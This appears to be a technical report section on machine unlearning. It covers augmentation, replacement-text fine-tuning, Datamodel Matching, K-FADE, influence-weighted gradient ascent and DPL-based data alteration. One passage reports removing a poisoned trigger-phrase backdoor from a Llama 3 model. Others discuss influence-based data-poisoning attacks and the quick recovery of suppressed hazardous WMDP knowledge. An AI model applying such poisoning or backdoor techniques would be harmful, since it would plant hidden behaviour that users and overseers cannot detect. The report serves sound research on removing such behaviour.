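Most image classifiers are trained on randomly altered copies of their images anyway. *Data Augmentation Improves Machine Unlearning* tests whether the choice of alterations affects unlearning by comparing no augmentation with six strategies: random cropping and flipping (the usual default), and that default combined with RandAugment, AutoAugment, Random Erasing, TrivialAugment or AugMix. The most successful was TrivialAugment, which applies simple changes such as rotations and colour shifts.

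The experiments applied each strategy to SalUn, random relabelling and plain fine-tuning on the retained data, using a ResNet-18. Each unlearned model had its own reference model, retrained with the same augmentation. The study reports that TrivialAugment cut SalUn's average gap to retraining by up to 40.12%, on CIFAR-100 with 10% of the data forgotten, but the individual gaps it lists imply a larger cut of about 59%. With 50% forgotten, it reports a reduction of 18.61%, but 18.61 is the average gap under default augmentation. The listed gaps imply a reduction of 39%.

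The next table shows the average gaps calculated from those figures, first with default augmentation and then with TrivialAugment added. This study uses a different attack from RMIA, so its values cannot be compared with those for AMUN.

| Method | CIFAR-10, 10% forgotten | CIFAR-10, 50% | CIFAR-100, 10% | CIFAR-100, 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SalUn | 1.2 → 2.2 | 2.9 → 2.9 | 19.2 → 7.8 | 18.6 → 11.3 |
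| Random relabelling | 1.8 → 3.6 | 3.0 → 4.2 | 22.7 → 11.5 | 22.0 → 14.0 |
| Fine-tuning | 3.4 → 2.2 | 5.8 → 3.5 | 15.6 → 10.3 | 21.7 → 14.0 |

TrivialAugment helped every method on CIFAR-100. On CIFAR-10 it helped only plain fine-tuning, and it roughly doubled the gap for SalUn and random relabelling when they forgot 10% of the data. When the methods had to forget a whole class, augmentation did not help random relabelling and sometimes made it worse.

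When 10% of the CIFAR-100 training images were to be forgotten, the retrained model misclassified 25% of them. SalUn misclassified 55%, because the wrong labels pushed it too far, and plain fine-tuning misclassified under 3%, because it barely forgot anything. TrivialAugment brought both methods closer to retraining, which misclassified 23% with the augmentation. SalUn's errors fell to 27% and fine-tuning's rose to 10%.

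The study's explanation is that augmentation reduces memorisation. A network that rarely sees exactly the same picture twice has to rely on features that survive the alterations, so it learns fewer details specific to any one picture. Zhao and colleagues found that memorised examples are harder to unlearn, so less memorisation should make unlearning easier. This is plausible, but the study did not measure memorisation. It also used the same augmentation in the original training and the unlearning, so the results do not show which stage was responsible. Computing the memorisation score introduced at the start of the report for each strategy would test the idea directly, though it would take many training runs.

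### Replacement text in language models

For a language model, the counterpart of a wrong label is a different continuation of the text. Eldan and Russinovich introduced the best-known version of this method in *Who's Harry Potter?* (2023), where they tried to make a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model forget the Harry Potter books. They wanted the model to continue a passage from the books as if it had never read them.

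Nobody had such a model, so they estimated its predictions. They first fine-tuned a copy of the model further on the books. Let $v_{\text{base}}$ be the original model's raw scores for every possible next token, and $v_{\text{reinf}}$ the scores of this reinforced copy. The replacement scores are

$$v_{\text{generic}} = v_{\text{base}} - \alpha \max(0,\; v_{\text{reinf}} - v_{\text{base}}).$$

A token whose score rises with extra training on the books is probably specific to them, so the formula lowers that score. Suppose that after "Harry took the train to" the original model scores "Hogwarts" at 8 and "school" at 6, and the reinforced copy scores them at 9 and 6. With $\alpha = 5$, the replacement scores are 3 and 6, so "school" now ranks above "Hogwarts". Eldan and Russinovich also replaced the books' names and made-up terms with ordinary ones and recorded how the model continued the translated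 text. They then fine-tuned the original model on the books with these generic continuations as the correct answers.

The fine-tuning took about one GPU-hour. Afterwards the model mostly failed to complete prompts about the books, and its scores on standard benchmarks barely changed. This is evidence that the model lost recall of the books and kept its general abilities. It doesn't show whether the model matches one retrained without the books, because there was no such version of Llama 2 to compare it with.

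Later methods use the same idea for other targets. In their 2026 survey, Xu and colleagues describe ToolDelete, which makes a model forget how to use a software tool by training it on responses that don't use the tool. Forgetting is evaluated by lower performance with the deleted tool and by membership tests, alongside checks on the tools and general tasks the model should keep. SSU handles a series of requests to remove copyrighted text. It combines random-label training with removing weight changes linked to the text, and aims to balance removal against general language ability.

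A developer who cannot change a model's weights can put altered labels in the prompt. ICUL fills the prompt with the examples to forget, given wrong labels or answers, and retained examples with correct ones. In classification tests, this lowered the model's confidence on the targeted examples and preserved test accuracy. Because the weights stay the same, the effect depends on keeping that text in the prompt.

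Unlike generic image labels, replacement text can contain a specific falsehood about a real person, which the model may then repeat in place of the original statement. WPU, a benchmark built from Wikipedia biographies, tests for such fabrications and for the loss of related facts. Training the model to answer "I don't know" avoids fabrication but may only suppress the original answer without removing it. Xu and colleagues hold that replacing an association counts as removal only to the extent that tests look for traces of the old one.

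Developers can compare unlearning with retraining when the unwanted facts are fictitious. TOFU, a benchmark of invented authors, adds its facts by fine-tuning, so training a reference model without some of those authors takes little compute. One method tested on TOFU, GradDiff, raises the loss on the forget set while lowering it on the retain set. Xu and colleagues report that when OpenUnlearning compared methods on TOFU under matched conditions, GradDiff strongly suppressed the target facts but lost points for privacy because its behaviour differed from the reference model's. Its ranking improved when the comparison left out privacy.

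## Unlearning with influence estimates in deep networks

Fine-tuning on altered data changes a model without estimating what retraining would have produced. Other methods estimate this, at least roughly, and use the estimate to decide how to change the model. Golatkar, Achille and Soatto made an early attempt with Fisher Forgetting, in *Eternal Sunshine of the Spotless Net* (2020). The method assumes that the unlearned model is close to the retrained one. It adds noise to each parameter in proportion to how much more the parameter matters for the forget set than for the retain set, as Fan, Liang and colleagues explain in *IMU* (2025).

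SOUL, which Jia, Zhang and colleagues introduced for language models in 2024, replaces a single influence update with a series of small ones. *SIMU* (Agarwal, Pamnani and Hakkani-Tur, 2025) gives the rule for each step. For each parameter, the rule divides a running average of the gradient by an estimate of the curvature, then caps the result so that a curvature near zero cannot cause a huge change. This diagonal estimate takes little memory, but it leaves out how changing one parameter alters the effect of changing another.

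### Gradient ascent without a target

Gradient ascent raises the loss on the forget set but doesn't indicate when to stop. The right stopping point for an example is the loss that a retrained model would have on it, which differs between examples. The loss should rise a lot for a memorised picture with a wrong label and barely move for a typical picture. Georgiev and colleagues call this the missing-targets problem. They also point out that the loss should rise on some retained examples. For example, if most pictures of an unusual kind of dog are in the forget set, a retrained model will do worse on the few that remain.

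They demonstrated the problem with SCRUB, a method that pushes a model's outputs away from the original ones on the forget set and keeps them close to the original ones on the retain set. For random CIFAR-10 images, they tracked how well the unlearned models' outputs fitted the range of outputs from retrained models. Images reached a good fit at different times, and many forgotten images then moved past it, so no single stopping time was right for all of them.

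### Predicting the retrained model's outputs

Georgiev and colleagues first tested what fine-tuning could achieve if a developer did know the targets. They retrained models without the forget set and recorded their outputs. They then fine-tuned the original model to minimise

$$\sum_x \big\|f_x(\theta) - f_x^{\text{retrained}}\big\|^2,$$

where $f_x(\theta)$ is the list of raw class scores for image $x$, and the sum covers the forget set and a sample of the retain set. The gradient shrinks to zero as each output reaches its target, so extra training rarely does harm. This procedure, oracle matching, took less than 5% of the computation of full retraining. A partly retrained model needed over 60% to do as well on the forget set. A sample of retained images equal to about 4% of the dataset was enough for the match to extend to most other retained images.

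The fine-tuning data has to include the forgotten examples. In a linear regression with 100 examples and 400 parameters, Georgiev and colleagues deleted five examples and compared the solutions before and after retraining. Less than 0.01% of the change lay in directions that the retained examples determine. Matching the retrained model's predictions on the retained examples alone therefore made almost no progress toward the retrained solution.

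In practice the developer doesn't have the retrained outputs, so Datamodel Matching predicts them. A datamodel is a function that takes a list of training examples and predicts what a model trained on them would output for one particular input. The linear version gives every training example $i$ a weight $\beta_i(x)$ and adds up the weights of the examples on the list. To find the weights, Georgiev and colleagues trained 20,000 networks, each on a random half $S_j$ of the training images, and recorded the output $y_j$ of each network on $x$. They then minimised

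$$\frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^m \Big(\sum_{i \in S_j} \beta_i(x) - y_j\Big)^2 + \lambda \sum_i |\beta_i(x)|.$$

The first term is the average squared error over the $m$ networks. The second favours solutions in which most weights are zero, since most training images have little effect on any given output. Each image needs a separate datamodel for every class.

To predict the effect of a deletion, the developer starts from the original model's output and subtracts the weights of the forgotten examples:

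$$h(x) = f_x(\theta) - \sum_{i \in F} \beta_i(x).$$

Suppose the model gives a forgotten picture a score of 8 for "dog". The forget set contains that picture, with a weight of 1.5, and a near copy, with a weight of 0.7. The new target is $8 - 1.5 - 0.7 = 5.8$. Datamodel Matching computes such targets for the forget set and a sample of the retain set, then fine-tunes the model to match them, as oracle matching does with the true outputs.

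The weights that link different examples clearly improve predictions when the forget set consists of related images, because similar images support each other's labels. For a random forget set, predictions based only on each image's weight on itself, which is its memorisation score, are just as good.

### KLoM and the results

To measure success, Georgiev and colleagues introduced KLoM, the KL divergence of margins. The margin measures how far a model's score for the correct class exceeds its scores for the other classes. For each image, the evaluator collects the margins of 100 retrained models and 100 unlearned models and sorts both groups into 20 bins. If $p_b$ is the share of retrained models in bin $b$ and $q_b$ the share of unlearned models, then

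$$\text{KLoM}(x) = \sum_b p_b \log\frac{p_b}{q_b}.$$

The score is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how much two distributions differ. It is zero when they match. If retrained models split evenly between two bins and unlearned models split 90 to 10, the score is 0.51. Empty bins count as 0.00001 to avoid division by zero, which limits the score to about 12.

A developer can pass U-LiRA, a membership attack described in a later section, by ruining the classifier. KLoM detects this because the ruined model's margins no longer resemble those of retrained models. But KLoM needs 100 retrained models for every forget set.

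The experiments used a ResNet-9 on CIFAR-10 and a ResNet-18 on Living-17, a subset of ImageNet that groups animals into 17 broad classes. Some forget sets were random, while others contained related images, such as dogs facing the same way or 200 pictures from one narrower category within a Living-17 class. Measured by KLoM, Datamodel Matching came close to full retraining on both datasets and did better than gradient ascent, SCRUB and fine-tuning on the retain set. These older methods often scored worse overall than leaving the model unchanged, even though Georgiev and colleagues tuned them separately for each forget set.

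The next table shows the percent accuracy of the CIFAR-10 models, with each method at the settings that gave its best KLoM on the forget set.

| Forget set | Gradient ascent | SCRUB | Datamodel Matching | Retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 random images | 88.48 | 88.36 | 89.70 | 88.51 |
| 100 related images | 88.07 | 81.99 | 89.86 | 88.51 |
| 500 images from two related groups | 10.92 | 85.36 | 89.89 | 88.46 |

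For all nine CIFAR-10 forget sets, Datamodel Matching was about one percentage point more accurate than retraining, a small difference that shows it did not imitate retraining perfectly. Its errors, as measured by KLoM, were also larger on a minority of the test images and especially of the retained images. Georgiev and colleagues suspect that fine-tuning on the predicted outputs undoes some of the original model's overfitting to its training data.

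### The cost of the datamodels

The comparison of computation leaves out fitting the datamodels, on the grounds that a developer fits them once and uses them for many requests. Training 20,000 networks on half the data takes about as much computation as 10,000 ordinary training runs. Each deletion request saves at most one run, so the method would reduce total computation only after more than 10,000 requests. Georgiev and colleagues found that 1,000 networks are enough for effective unlearning, which lowers the threshold to about 500 requests. But they tested only single requests, and expect that after many updates the model may have changed so much that the datamodels need recalibrating.

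As the number of networks used to estimate the datamodels increased from 1,000 to 40,000, the linear datamodeling score kept rising, but unlearning, as measured by KLoM, levelled off. This is probably because the linear datamodeling score tests predictions for random halves of the dataset, while unlearning removes a small group of images from the full dataset.

This made it reasonable to try a much rougher estimate. Georgiev and colleagues replaced the fitted weights with scores from TRAK, which approximates an influence function. The scores took about a thousandth of the computation that the fitted weights did. Unlearning became less accurate but was still better than the older methods for the same amount of fine-tuning. The method still needs a separate datamodel for every class, which is a serious obstacle for language models because they choose among tens of thousands of possible tokens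 at each step.

### Deriving the K-FADE step

McKinney and colleagues developed K-FADE (K-FAC for Distribution Erasure) mainly for output suppression, which means stopping a language model from producing certain text, whatever training data caused it. They distinguish this from approximating retraining, where the developer knows which examples to remove and wants the model that would have resulted without them. K-FADE uses the same kind of update for both goals. They exclude cases where people withdraw their own data, because removal then has to take priority over keeping the model useful.

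The method looks for a parameter change $\delta$ that raises the loss $L_F$ on the forget set as much as possible while barely changing the outputs on retained text. For a small $\delta$, the forget loss is roughly linear. With $g$ for its gradient,

$$L_F(\theta + \delta) \approx L_F(\theta) + g^\top\delta.$$

The change in retained outputs is the KL divergence between the model's old and new predictions, averaged over the retained text. This divergence is zero at $\delta = 0$ and cannot be negative, so $\delta = 0$ is a minimum and there is no linear term. The first term that remains is quadratic:

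$$\text{KL}(\delta) \approx \tfrac12\,\delta^\top G\,\delta,$$

where $G$ is the Gauss-Newton matrix on the retained text. If the developer allows a divergence of $\alpha^2/2$, the problem is to maximise $g^\top\delta$ subject to $\delta^\top G\,\delta = \alpha^2$. At the best $\delta$, the gradients of these two expressions are parallel, so $G\delta$ is a multiple of $g$ and $\delta$ is a multiple of $G^{-1}g$. The constraint then fixes its length:

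$$\delta = \alpha\,\frac{G^{-1}g}{\sqrt{g^\top G^{-1}g}}.$$

For example, suppose a model has two parameters, $G$ has a curvature of 1 along the first and 0.01 along the second, and the forget gradient is 1 along both. Gradient ascent moves both parameters equally. The Gauss-Newton step moves the second parameter 100 times as far as the first, because the model's outputs on the retained text hardly depend on it. For the same predicted change in retained outputs, gradient ascent raises the forget loss by about $2\alpha$, while the Gauss-Newton step raises it by about $10\alpha$.

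The direction $G^{-1}g$ is the one that an influence function gives for deleting the forget set, with the Gauss-Newton matrix in place of the Hessian. The step length differs because the developer sets it through $\alpha$ instead of computing it from the size of the forget set. The step therefore cannot fall short in the way that influence estimates for large groups do, but the formula does not ensure that it stops at the retrained model.

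### Making the step practical

A language model's $G$ is far too large to store. Methods that compute $G^{-1}g$ from small batches would protect the model's behaviour only on the text in those batches. K-FAC replaces each layer's curvature with two small matrices and can collect information from the whole retain set before the developer takes a step. McKinney and colleagues applied it to the multilayer perceptron layers and added damping before inverting. They left the forget set out of the curvature estimate because including it generally did more harm to retained behaviour.

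In tests on Phi-1.5, a small language model, unlearning with K-FAC or EK-FAC curvature estimates changed the outputs meant to be preserved much less than unlearning with a diagonal estimate like SOUL's, for the same degree of forgetting. Fitting EK-FAC on the full retain set took about as long as retraining the model on the fine-tuning data, which removed much of the speed advantage. Using K-FAC, or fitting EK-FAC on fewer examples, was faster. In models from 0.5 to 14 billion parameters, the time to fit EK-FAC grew roughly in proportion to model size.

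For output suppression, McKinney and colleagues also replaced the cross-entropy loss, whose gradient is close to zero on text that the model predicts confidently. If $p$ is the probability of the unwanted token, their loss is $\log\frac{1-p}{p}$. Its derivative with respect to the token's raw score always has size 1, so the update also works on confidently predicted text.

### K-FADE on invented authors

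Forget Quality in TOFU, the benchmark of invented authors, is the p-value of a statistical test that compares the unlearned model with the retrained one. For each question about a forgotten author, the evaluator divides the average probability of several wrong answers by the probability of the right one, after adjusting for length. The test compares the two models' ratios. A p-value near 1 means the test found almost no difference, while one below 0.05 usually counts as a detectable difference.

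McKinney and colleagues applied a single K-FADE step to the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2. They compared it with methods including SimNPO, a simplified form of negative preference optimisation (NPO), which is a version of gradient ascent that makes smaller updates on text once the model assigns it a low probability. The table gives results for forgetting 10% of the authors. Model utility combines nine measures on retained authors, real authors and general facts. The last column shows how closely the model's answers about retained authors overlap with the correct ones.

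| Method | Forget Quality | Model utility | Overlap on retained authors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retraining | 1.00 | 0.61 | 0.98 |
| Gradient ascent | $2 \times 10^{-16}$ | 0.63 | 0.70 |
| GradDiff | 0.0003 | 0.07 | 0.09 |
| SOUL with GradDiff | $6 \times 10^{-14}$ | 0.58 | 0.45 |
| SimNPO | 0.02 | 0.52 | 0.44 |
| K-FADE | 0.85 | 0.57 | 0.52 |

K-FADE was the only unlearning method that the test could not distinguish from retraining. When 5% of the authors were to be forgotten, it scored 0.87 and SimNPO scored 0.63. This is good evidence that a curvature estimate helps. However, the last column shows that after K-FADE, the model's answers about authors it was supposed to remember overlapped with the correct ones about half as much as the retrained model's did, a large loss that the utility score partly hides.

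Forget Quality can also miss differences in the text a model generates. Before unlearning, the model's answer was correct: Hina Ameen, an invented author, wrote about geology. The retrained model's answer was fluent but wrong, naming horror as her genre. After K-FADE, the answer was a broken sentence that repeated "Hina" over and over.

The figures for K-FADE and the methods compared with it come from the settings with the highest product of Forget Quality and utility. Computing Forget Quality requires a retrained model, so a developer with a real unlearning request could not choose the step size this way. K-FADE still has a missing-targets problem, because a single step size determines how much the loss rises on every forgotten example.

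### Suppressing hazardous answers

The Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP) benchmark contains multiple-choice questions on subjects such as dangerous biology and cyberattacks. It has no retrained model for comparison, so the test measures only suppression and side effects. McKinney and colleagues applied four K-FADE steps for biology and four for cybersecurity to Zephyr, a chat model with 7 billion parameters. They compared the result with RMU, which disrupts the model's internal activations on the unwanted text, and ELM, which trains the model towards harmless, coherent replies.

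| Model | Biology (%) | Cybersecurity (%) | General knowledge (%) | Fluency (out of 10) | Change in ordinary outputs (KL) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 64.3 | 44.7 | 58.4 | 7.2 | 0 |
| ELM | 29.8 | 27.3 | 56.7 | 6.86 | 0.067 |
| RMU | 30.4 | 27.1 | 57.5 | 6.71 | 0.053 |
| K-FADE | 30.1 | 27.7 | 57.2 | 6.91 | 0.029 |

All three methods brought accuracy on the hazardous questions close to the 25% expected from guessing. K-FADE did better in the last column, which gives the average change in the model's predictions on answers to 30,000 ordinary instructions. K-FADE never used those instructions to estimate the curvature, so the low figure shows that it also preserved the model's behavior on text it was not fitted to.

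The average also hides some severe failures. When asked the ordinary textbook question of how a virus enters a host cell, the K-FADE model produced a string of brackets and the syllable "Ant". RMU failed similarly on passages about smallpox and Ebola, while ELM damaged the model's answers about simple computer programs. A model that had never read the hazardous papers would presumably still write coherent sentences about viruses.

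### Applying the update again

After 200 steps of fine-tuning on harmless biology papers, all the unlearned models regained nearly all their accuracy on the biology questions. Even fine-tuning on Wikipedia text restored the accuracy of the ELM and RMU models. K-FADE held up better against the Wikipedia text, but not against the biology papers. This quick recovery suggests that the methods had suppressed much of the unwanted knowledge without removing it.

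A developer who still controls the model can repair it without computing a new update. McKinney and colleagues subtracted the original parameters from the unlearned ones and added the difference to the fine-tuned model:

$$\theta_{\text{repaired}} = \theta_{\text{fine-tuned}} + (\theta_{\text{unlearned}} - \theta_{\text{original}}).$$

This lowered accuracy on the biology questions again, even when the fine-tuning data had included some of the hazardous text. It worked better with K-FADE's update than with those of RMU and ELM. The approach would suit a company that lets customers fine-tune a model on its servers, but it gives no protection once someone else has the weights. McKinney and colleagues offer no formal guarantee for any use of K-FADE.

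### Using influence to weight examples

Several methods from 2025 use influence-like scores only to decide how strongly to apply gradient ascent to each example, or which parts of the model to change.

**IMU** stays closest to the influence formula. It estimates how much deleting each forgotten example would raise the loss on the whole forget set, and gives more weight to examples with larger scores. Fan and colleagues compute these scores for the network's last layer only. They assume that the retain set is unavailable, so they take the curvature from the forget set and keep only its diagonal. The last-layer scores ranked examples almost exactly as full-network scores did (rank correlation 0.992), but this compares one influence estimate with another, not with retraining.

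When IMU removed one class from a CIFAR-10 classifier, accuracy on that class fell to 0.18%. Test accuracy was 93.38%, compared with 94.41% after retraining and 72.43% after plain gradient ascent. IMU updates only the last layer, so everything the earlier layers learned from the class remains in the model.

**GUARD** drops the curvature completely. Niu, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *GUARD*, score each forgotten example by the product of its gradient $g_i$ and the average gradient $\bar g_r$ on the retain set. A high score means that gradient ascent on this example would also raise the loss on retained data, so the example gets a low weight:

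$$w_i = n_F\,\frac{e^{-a_i/\tau}}{\sum_{j \in F} e^{-a_j/\tau}}, \qquad a_i = \bar g_r^\top g_i.$$

Here $n_F$ is the number of forgotten examples, and $\tau$ controls how uneven the weights are. If $\tau = 0.03$ and two examples have scores of 0 and 0.03, their weights are 1.46 and 0.54.

On TOFU with 10% of the authors to forget, adding GUARD to NPO raised the overlap with correct answers about retained authors from 78.5% to 89.3%. The overlap for forgotten authors stayed about the same, at 33.8% compared with 35.2%. GUARD unlearns some examples less than others by design. This is sensible for keeping a model useful, but harder to justify if each example belongs to a person who asked for deletion. Niu and colleagues also prove that GUARD balances forgetting and retention better than gradient ascent under a certain condition, but the condition held in only 28% of their checks on TOFU.

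**RapidUn** (Zhao, Lin and Zhao, 2025) estimates how each example in a small forget set and a small retain set affects the others, using RapidIn, a fast approximation that compares gradients token by token. It combines the estimates into one score per example, then rescales and clips the scores to give weights that average 1. This discards the size of the predicted effect. The weights control gradient ascent on the forget set and ordinary training on the retain set, both through LoRA.

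One test of RapidUn used a Llama 3 model with 8 billion parameters that had learned from poisoned examples to answer certain trigger phrases with science fiction. The unlearning used only about 40 poisoned examples and 120 clean ones. The triggers worked 84.4% of the time before unlearning, 25.3% after unlearning with equal weights and 15.3% with RapidUn's weights. Retraining on all the clean data reduced the rate to 5.0%.

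**SIMU** has the weakest connection to influence functions. Agarwal and colleagues score neurons instead of training examples. They raise a neuron's activation from zero to its normal level in small steps and add up how strongly the loss on the forget set responds. They then apply a SOUL-style update to the highest-scoring neurons and the attention layers, and freeze the rest. On TOFU, Llama 2 kept 78.00% of its exact answers on retained questions, compared with 72.25% for the SOUL-style method without neuron selection. But it also answered 20% of the forgotten questions exactly, compared with 10.25%, so at least part of the gain in retention may come from weaker forgetting.

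### Why an imperfect estimate can be useful

Errors in the influence-based weights do limited harm because gradient ascent causes most of the forgetting. In the RapidUn experiment, gradient ascent with equal weights made the triggers 59 percentage points less effective, compared with 69 points with influence-based weights. Poor influence scores would lose some or all of that 10-point difference.

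Datamodel Matching tolerates errors for a different reason. The developer can read the original model's output exactly and has to estimate only the shift. In the earlier example, the dog picture's score should fall from 8 to 5.8. If the datamodel overestimates the shift by 20%, the target becomes 5.36, and fine-tuning stops there. Gradient ascent has no target score at which to stop.

A small K-FADE step still raises the forget loss if $G^{-1}$ is replaced with any matrix $M$ that has only positive curvature, however inaccurate. This is because a small step along $Mg$ changes that loss in proportion to $g^\top M g$, which is always positive. Errors in $M$ only make the step change the retained outputs more than necessary, and the developer can measure that change without a retrained model.

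A curvature estimate can be accurate enough to suppress an output but much too inaccurate to reproduce the retrained model. In the two-parameter example, suppose the developer estimates the second curvature as 0.03 when it is really 0.01. For the same true change in retained outputs, the step raises the forget loss by $9.87\alpha$, less than 2% below the best possible $10.05\alpha$. But if the developer used the same estimate in an ordinary influence update to imitate retraining, the second parameter would move only a third as far as it would with the correct curvature.

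## Using influence estimates to choose which data to alter

The methods in the previous section use influence estimates to change the model's parameters or outputs, or to weight gradient ascent. A developer can also use the estimates to alter the data, by working out how a deletion would shift the parameters and then changing some training images so that ordinary training produces that shift. A less ambitious approach uses the estimates only to choose which examples to alter, not to determine their new content. Two studies from September 2026 tested these uses and got very different results.

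### From a deletion to a change in the pixels

Suppose a developer is about to make one more training update on a set of images $C$, and can first add a small change $\delta$ to their pixels. With learning rate $\eta$, the update shifts the parameters by

$$\Delta(\delta) = -\eta\,\nabla L_C(\hat\theta;\, \delta).$$

The developer wants this shift to be as close as possible to $d$, the shift that deleting the forget set would cause. The group formula from earlier gives

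$$d \approx \frac{\rho}{1-\rho}\,H_R^{-1}\,\nabla L_F(\hat\theta).$$

Let $B$ be the matrix that describes how the gradient on $C$ responds to each pixel. A small $\delta$ changes that gradient by about $B\delta$, so

$$\Delta(\delta) \approx \Delta_0 - \eta B\delta,$$

where $\Delta_0$ is the shift that the unaltered images would cause. The mismatch is $J(\delta) = \tfrac12\|\Delta(\delta) - d\|^2$, and its gradient at $\delta = 0$ is $-\eta B^\top(\Delta_0 - d)$. The mismatch therefore falls fastest if $\delta$ points along $B^\top(\Delta_0 - d)$. If $\Delta_0$ is small enough to ignore, substituting for $d$ and dropping the positive constants gives

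$$\delta \propto -B^\top H_R^{-1}\,\nabla L_F(\hat\theta).$$

Wu and colleagues prove this result. The inverse Hessian turns the forget-set gradient into a parameter shift, and $B^\top$ translates that shift into pixels.

Koh and Liang derived almost the same formula in 2017 for an attack. They used the gradient of the loss on a test image in place of $\nabla L_F$. The resulting changes to training images were too faint to see but could make a network misclassify the test image. *Infusion*, by Rosser, Kirk and colleagues, also uses influence estimates to make small edits to training data that change a model's behaviour in a chosen way. An attacker only has to change a few chosen outputs, whereas unlearning has to reproduce the retrained model's behaviour on every input.

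### Why the match is only local

The earlier example with the numbers 1, 2, 3 and 10 shows what the formula leaves out. The model's parameter is the mean, 4, and deleting 10 should lower it by 2. Suppose the developer adds the same $\delta$ to each of the remaining numbers. Their average gradient is then $\theta - 2 - \delta$, so $B = -1$. With $\nabla L_F = -6$ and $H_R = 1$, the formula gives a negative $\delta$, which is the correct sign because lowering the remaining numbers lowers the parameter.

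At a learning rate of 0.1, however, one update on the unaltered numbers shifts the parameter by only $-0.2$. A shift of $-2$ requires $\delta = -18$, which turns the numbers into $-17$, $-16$ and $-15$. The altered data imitate the deletion for only one update, because a second would take the parameter from 2 to 0.2, and further training would bring it close to $-16$.

Images are further restricted because pixel values have fixed limits and the derivation holds only for small changes. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 colour values and a ResNet-18 has about 11 million parameters, so small changes to one image can produce only a tiny fraction of the possible parameter shifts. The target $d$ is also approximate, for the reasons given earlier.

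Two models with similar parameters may still behave differently. Wu and colleagues bound the difference in behaviour by the distance between the parameters, but only for measures that change smoothly with the parameters. Accuracy can jump when a tiny change in the parameters moves an image across a decision boundary.

### Deep Perturbation Learning as a means of deletion

*Deep Perturbation Learning* (Song, Gong and colleagues, 2023) introduced the method, known as DPL, to make networks more accurate. DPL learns small changes to the training images, alternating between updating those changes and updating the network's weights. Wu and colleagues adapted it for deletion, using the formula above with a damped Hessian.

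They trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 and deleted a random 5,000 of the 50,000 training images. They tested whether DPL could delete the images' influence directly, help accuracy while another method did the forgetting, or provide a starting point for AMUN's search for adversarial examples. For each role, they chose a simpler alternative and pass criteria set in advance. They ran the final tests with three random seeds and compared each run with a model retrained from the same seed.

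The next table gives the results for direct deletion with the first seed. The membership statistic comes from an attack based on the model's confidence. The average gap is the mean difference from retraining in that statistic and in accuracy on the forgotten, retained and test images.

| Model | Forgotten (%) | Test (%) | Membership statistic | RMIA score (%) | Average gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
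| Retrained | 94.58 | 94.39 | 12.38 | 49.58 | 0 |
| SalUn | 99.04 | 94.27 | 10.04 | 50.65 | 1.745 |
| AMUN | 99.72 | 93.47 | 2.92 | 53.03 | 3.935 |
| DPL, best version | 100.00 | 94.53 | 0.48 | 54.14 | 4.366 |

DPL kept the model accurate but hardly made it forget anything. The model still correctly classified every image it was meant to forget, and RMIA separated those images from test images more easily than it did after SalUn or AMUN. DPL had an advantage in this comparison, because Wu and colleagues picked its best version after seeing the results.

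Stronger changes to the images raised the loss on the forgotten images more than on the retained ones, but they also reduced test accuracy substantially. With a version that preserved accuracy, a short round of training changed accuracy on the forgotten images by only 0.098 percentage points more than on the retained ones, a difference of one image in the sample of 1,024. Fine-tuning on unaltered images did at least as well.

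Gradient ascent failed in the opposite way. It ruined the classifier, as described earlier, and its average gap over nine runs was 64.79.

### Accuracy and adversarial starting points

For the second role, the model was trained to forget using adversarial examples, with a small extra loss term to protect its accuracy. This term used retained images, either unaltered or altered by DPL. For the third role, AMUN's search started from the clean image (its usual starting point), an image altered by DPL, or an image altered by the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which changes every pixel by the same small amount in whichever direction raises the loss.

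The table shows how much larger the average gap was with DPL than with each alternative, so negative numbers favour DPL.

| Role | Alternative | Seed 1 | Seed 10 | Seed 100 | Seeds passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct deletion | Unaltered images | +0.063 | +0.033 | −0.011 | 0 of 3 |
| Aid to accuracy | Unaltered retained images | −0.023 | −0.044 | +0.168 | 1 of 3 |
| Start for AMUN | Clean image | +0.195 | +0.036 | −0.310 | 0 of 3 |
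| Start for AMUN | FGSM | −0.052 | −0.071 | +0.153 | 0 of 3 |

When tested as a way to improve accuracy, DPL passed with seed 10. With seed 1 it failed because accuracy on the retained images was 0.018 points lower, or about eight images out of 45,000. With seed 100 it raised test accuracy by 1.37 points but moved the membership statistic 2.14 points further from retraining. Three seeds are too few to tell whether DPL has a small real benefit.

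DPL failed the test as a starting point for AMUN because it had to beat both alternatives and ranked between them with every seed. It also made the whole procedure 30% to 36% slower than it was with the faster alternative, because computing the influence direction took about a minute.

### Errors in the code

Wu and colleagues audited the code and found errors that could have invalidated the test. The program computed the changes on images it had randomly cropped, flipped and rescaled, then added them to the original images, so a change meant for the left side of an image could end up on the right. They prove that, for a small enough step, a faulty direction reduces the mismatch only if its inner product with the correct direction is positive, which a random flip does not guarantee. They corrected this error before producing the results above.

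DPL also computes changes to labels, but these were so small that they were lost to rounding in the computer's number format. The labels stayed the same, so any effect in the label-only experiments came from the fine-tuning.

Another error is in AMUN's public code, which forces every value of the starting image into the range from 0 to 1, even though the image has been rescaled and can have values outside that range. Wu and colleagues kept this error in their main comparison but corrected it in the final test of starting points. With the clean-image start and three search steps per stage, the corrected AMUN had average gaps of 0.779, 0.408 and 1.114 for the three seeds. With the uncorrected code and the same number of steps, the average gap was 3.813 for seed 1.

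Most of AMUN's large gap therefore seems to come from the code. For seed 1, the corrected version had a gap of 1.745, which was closer to retraining than SalUn. This largely explains why Wu and colleagues measured a gap of 3.92 over nine runs when AMUN did much better in its original study. It also means that DPL failed as a deletion method even though its gap only had to be smaller than the uncorrected AMUN's.

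A test on Tiny ImageNet, a larger collection of small photographs, had a similar problem. The original network was 57.59% accurate when its test images were rescaled like its training images, but the public evaluation code omitted this step, which reduced accuracy to 12.28%. Restoring the step during AMUN's search raised AMUN's test accuracy from 26.62% to 55.57%, a larger change than any produced by the choice of starting point. The result for direct deletion was inconclusive because both models were under 12% accurate. DPL gave no benefit in the other two roles.

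### What the negative result covers

The influence calculation had not converged. Wu and colleagues used 20 steps of conjugate gradients to solve $Hv = \nabla L_F$ for the vector $v$. The remaining error was 98.5% of the length of $\nabla L_F$. Setting $v$ to zero would have left an error of 100%, so the 20 steps had barely reduced it. After 80 steps the error was still 98.0%, and the resulting changes to the images pointed in a very different direction, with a cosine similarity of only 0.219 to those from 20 steps.

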